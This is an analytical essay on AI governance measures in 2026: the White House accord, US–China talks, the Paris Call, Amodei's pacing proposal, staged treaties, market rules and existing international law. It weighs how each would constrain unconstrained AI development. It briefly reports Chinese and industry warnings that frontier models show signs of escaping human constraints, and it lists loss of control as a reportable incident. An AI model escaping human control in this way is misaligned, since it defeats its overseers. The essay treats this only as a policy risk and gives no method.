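### What governments and companies have agreed so far

The main American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not only for systems smarter than humans. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent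 committee of the board. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The signatories disagreed about how much it achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they "will aim" to hold board reviews by then too. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,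 notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

Auditors could usefully discover that a company's controls don't work. But a company could pass every audit while training an unconstrained system, because the accord does not limit what anyone may build.

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first meeting in September, when Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments then agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a channel for handling AI incidents.

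Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report says Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two days before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

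Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the leaders clearly differed in emphasis, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

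Official Chinese publications have also expressed more concern. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). That month, China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

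In terms of the two tables, the essay is weak evidence that China's estimate of p is rising, which the United States would need to know before it could trust an agreement. The evidence is weak because a follower that secretly intended to race would also want the leader to worry and slow down. Accepting inspectors would be more convincing, because China would have to give something up.

Other countries have mostly agreed on principles. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on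 AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is more specific. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

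Some of the strongest requests have come from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

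Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. The worry is reasonable because compliance could burden small companies more. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Amodei's. Congress could also exempt smaller developers from the expensive parts. The danger Amodei describes could be real even if his motives were entirely selfish.

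The table compares these measures with what a strategy based on limited AI would need:

| | Who is bound | What is limited | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for limited AI | Every state that could build an unconstrained system, including its armed forces | The training, chips and research that lead to one | Inspectors whom rival states trust | A response within the breakout time |
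| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing | Company staff, boards and auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| US–China talks | Two governments | Possibly military decisions made without humans | Nobody announced | Nothing announced |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | No common limits | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No penalty announced |
| Guterres's proposal | Countries that join | Undecided | An independent body | Undecided |
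| Amodei's proposal | Leading developers under American law | Risky training, and the speed at which AI helps build stronger AI | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | The government could block training |

Amodei's proposal comes closest, but it is not law and would not bind China. The existing measures mainly produce information, such as audits, test results and warnings. There is no limit to enforce yet, but a government would need this information to enforce one.

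The accord's four layers also offer no particular benefit to limited designs. They apply to a frontier model whether it is an agent or a question-answerer, so a developer that gave up autonomy for safety would face the same paperwork as its rivals and have a less marketable product.

### Building an agreement in stages

Finding common ground may be easier than the public arguments suggest. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that governments already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that people can't control. South Korean law, a Chinese safety framework and a bipartisan American draft bill all single out models trained with roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Governments could start with narrow, practical rules, as civil aviation and nuclear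 safety did, and extend them later.

Those thresholds mostly determine which models need extra scrutiny, not which ones are illegal. They are about a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The two kinds of rule could still share much of the same inspection system, because inspectors have to measure training compute in either case. Scher and colleagues therefore include a staged plan that starts from present conditions and builds up to their full agreement.

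In a stag hunt, the early stages can build trust. If a government is 40 per cent confident that its rival is complying, and each stage would expose a cheating rival half the time, its confidence rises to 57 per cent after one stage with no violation found, and to 84 per cent after three. A government that needed 50 per cent confidence to cooperate would have enough after the first stage.

The weakness of this calculation is that a clever cheat would obey the early rules, which require little sacrifice, and break the later ones. Agreeing to rules in stages also takes time. After the partial test ban of 1963, governments took until 1996 to complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it has never entered into force. AI rivals may have much less time, especially if a violator needs less time to catch up as a pause goes on, as in Gan's model.

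The early stages would give a developer of limited AI very little protection. It might learn from test results and incident alerts that a rival was building something dangerous, but the rival would not have to stop. Substantial protection would begin only when a later stage limited training or chips.

### A small group of leading states

The United States and China could make an agreement without waiting for the rest of the world. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190, and the companies closest to superintelligence are in those two countries.

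The terms of an agreement would matter more than the number of states that joined it. GCSP reports that in May, Bessent described plans for a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. This would be non-proliferation in the strict sense, and it might protect a developer of limited AI from a criminal group. But American and Chinese companies could still build unconstrained systems and outcompete that developer.

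A moratorium that bound both countries would protect it much better by removing the strongest commercial rivals and the most likely source of a catastrophe. The protection might last only a couple of years, which is how long Scher and colleagues think the next developer would need to catch up. To extend it, the two governments would have to bring in the countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

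The two governments might also write such an agreement to favor themselves, by exempting their armed forces or allowing research that kept everyone else behind. A developer of limited AI in Canada would then have fewer competitors but would still be exposed to a US or Chinese military project.

### Middle powers

Countries that can't build superintelligence still have customers that AI companies want. In his September statement, Aguirre called on every country to adopt licensing and liability rules like those he had proposed in 2025, and to bar companies from its market if they don't meet basic safety requirements.

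Market rules could considerably help developers of limited AI compete. If the European Union, Japan and Canada bought only AI with strict limits on autonomy, a company that made it would have a large market where unconstrained agents could not undercut it. These governments could also pay for such systems directly, for example in hospitals and public laboratories, which would be easier than persuading Washington to change its policy.

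Restrictions on market access would be much less effective against a catastrophe. A company that had lost its European customers could still train a superintelligence in Texas and use it only internally. Losing the revenue might slow the company down, but it might accept that if it expected enormous power or profit from superintelligence. Middle powers that control essential parts of the chip supply have more influence over the company than countries that only buy its products, but they would have to be willing to use that influence against an ally.

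### Legal duties that already apply

States already have some obligations to prevent cross-border harm, even without a new treaty. The best-known precedent involving a private company is the Trail Smelter case. Fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farmland in the United States, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. By analogy, a government that knowingly let a company build an AI likely to devastate other countries would probably violate international law.

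Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. The warnings could also strengthen a case under existing law, because a government that has heard them would find it harder to claim the harm was unforeseeable. But that law would be hard to enforce, since neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A judgment after a catastrophe would also come too late to prevent the harm.

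Domestic rules are easier to enforce but narrower. GCSP notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control, and that New York requires reports within about 72 hours. The European Union imposes extra safety obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. ETO's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* describes a framework under which American companies can give the government up to 30 days' access to test a model before release, but GCSP says that this is voluntary.

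These laws would give a limited developer earlier warning of some dangers and perhaps a better chance of compensation for small harms. They would not stop a rival from going ahead with an unconstrained system if it tested the system and filed its reports on time.
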